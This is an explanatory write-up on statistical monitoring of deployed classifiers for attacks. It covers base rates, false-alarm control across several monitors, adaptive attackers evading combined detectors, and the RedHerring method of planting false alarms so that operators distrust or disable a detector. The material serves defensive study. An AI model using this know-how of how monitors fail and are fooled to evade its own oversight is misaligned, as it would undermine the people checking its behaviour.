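The detectors that judge inputs one at a time can't reliably pick out rare attacks. Suppose one in 10,000 inputs is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. In a stream of a million inputs, it raises 90 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 560 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the false-alarm rates of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%.

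Counting the alarms doesn't help when attacks are this rare. The expected total rises by only 85, or 0.4 standard deviations, and the operator would need about 41 million inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. But if 1% of inputs are attacks, the expected total rises from 50,000 to 58,500, or 39 standard deviations. The operator then needs only about 4,300 inputs for the same chance of detection, and doesn't have to label any of them.

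The figure of 39 standard deviations accounts only for chance variation in the current stream. A harmless rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 5.85% would give the operator the same total. With 1,000 clean reference inputs, the standard error of the normal rate is 0.69 percentage points, so the rise is only 1.2 standard deviations, compared with about 12 for 100,000 reference inputs.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. Applied to attacks, the usual formula is

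a = (r − f) / (d − f)

where a is the attacked share, r is the observed alarm rate, f is the false-alarm rate and d is the share of attacks that the detector catches. With r = 5.85%, f = 5% and d = 90%, the result is 1%. If f is really 6%, the result is negative, a weakness that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) also notes.

Researchers ran into this difficulty when they studied Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara county in April 2020. They first estimated the false-positive rate from 371 samples known to be negative, three of which tested positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) found that, with so few samples, all but one of the methods it compared gave a range that included zero for the share of people with antibodies. A later set of 3,324 negative samples, 16 of which tested positive, narrowed the plausible range for the false-positive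 rate from roughly 0.2–2.3% to 0.3–0.8%.

Weak alarms can also help the operator choose which inputs to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the most unusual inputs to find out whether a detected change is harmful. Suppose the classifier normally gets 20% of flagged inputs wrong. In the example with 1% of inputs attacked, 15% of alarms are real, so the error rate among flagged inputs rises to 32%. The operator can detect the change by labelling about 73 flagged inputs instead of 3,400 random ones. But if an adaptive attacker evades the detector, the attacker's inputs won't be flagged, so the operator should still label some random inputs.

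### Combining monitors without multiplying false alarms

An operator might run four monitors, covering class counts, confidence, inputs and activations. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the four monitors, so each gets 5% / 4 = 1.25%. The chance that at least one raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of their rates, so the overall rate is at most 5%, however the monitors are related. The Šidák correction allows each monitor a slightly higher rate, 1.27%, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that it assumes the monitors are independent.

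The stricter thresholds require more data. When four monitors split the 5% false-alarm rate equally, a one-sided monitor needs about 54% more inputs to keep 80% power, and a label audit for the 10% attack needs 68 labels instead of 47. Daily testing raises these requirements further. To keep the chance of any false alarm within 5% over 30 days, each of the four monitors can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.04% per day, so it needs about 2.8 times as many inputs as a single test at 5%.

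Without careful thresholds, false alarms can become routine. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on income data that hadn't changed. With a threshold of 0.2, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when they had 200. Singh warns that engineers may start to ignore or switch off such monitors. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced both false alarms and sensitivity, but the detailed tables list the same number of false alarms with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

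Correlated monitors add less because they repeat much of the same evidence. Suppose the operator averages the scores of four equally good monitors, and ρ is the correlation between their chance variations. The average needs (1 + 3ρ) / 4 as many inputs as a single monitor. That is 25% if the monitors are independent, 62.5% if ρ is 0.5 and 92.5% if ρ is 0.9. Confidence and activations come from the same network and inputs, so their correlation may be high.

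Another option is to raise an alarm only when at least two of the four monitors fire. If each monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate, the overall rate is 1.4% when the monitors are independent, but 5% when they always fire together. *VSCOUT* (2026) uses a two-of-four rule of this kind and checks the overall rate on normal data because some of its indicators are correlated.

An attacker can also evade several monitors at once. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three separately designed detectors and found that an adaptive attacker could evade the combination almost as easily as the strongest detector alone.

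### False alarms planted by an attacker

An attacker can also try to make operators distrust a detector. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that a detector flagged them as attacks while the classifier still labelled them correctly. Across four collections of texts and three detectors, the detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the collection. The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or improved, so class counts would be of little use in spotting the attack.

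Rusert then showed three people the classifier's and the detector's answers and asked them to judge whether each text was under attack. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of ordinary attacks, but on only 41% of the planted false alarms. The study used only 40 texts of each kind, and the three people agreed with one another only moderately. An operator who reacts to these false alarms by raising the threshold or switching off the detector makes a later attack easier.

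Planted alarms also undermine the label-free accuracy monitors. Amoukou and colleagues note that their assumption would fail substantially only if a change specifically affected inputs that look misclassified but aren't. They consider this unlikely in ordinary data, but an attacker could cause it deliberately.

As a first defence, Rusert proposes checking the classifier's confidence before accepting an alarm. For one detector on news articles, this raised accuracy on planted false alarms from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. An attacker who causes confident mistakes could also get real alarms dismissed. A random label audit avoids this problem because a real attack raises the error rate even if the classifier is confident, whereas planted alarms raise only the alarm rate.
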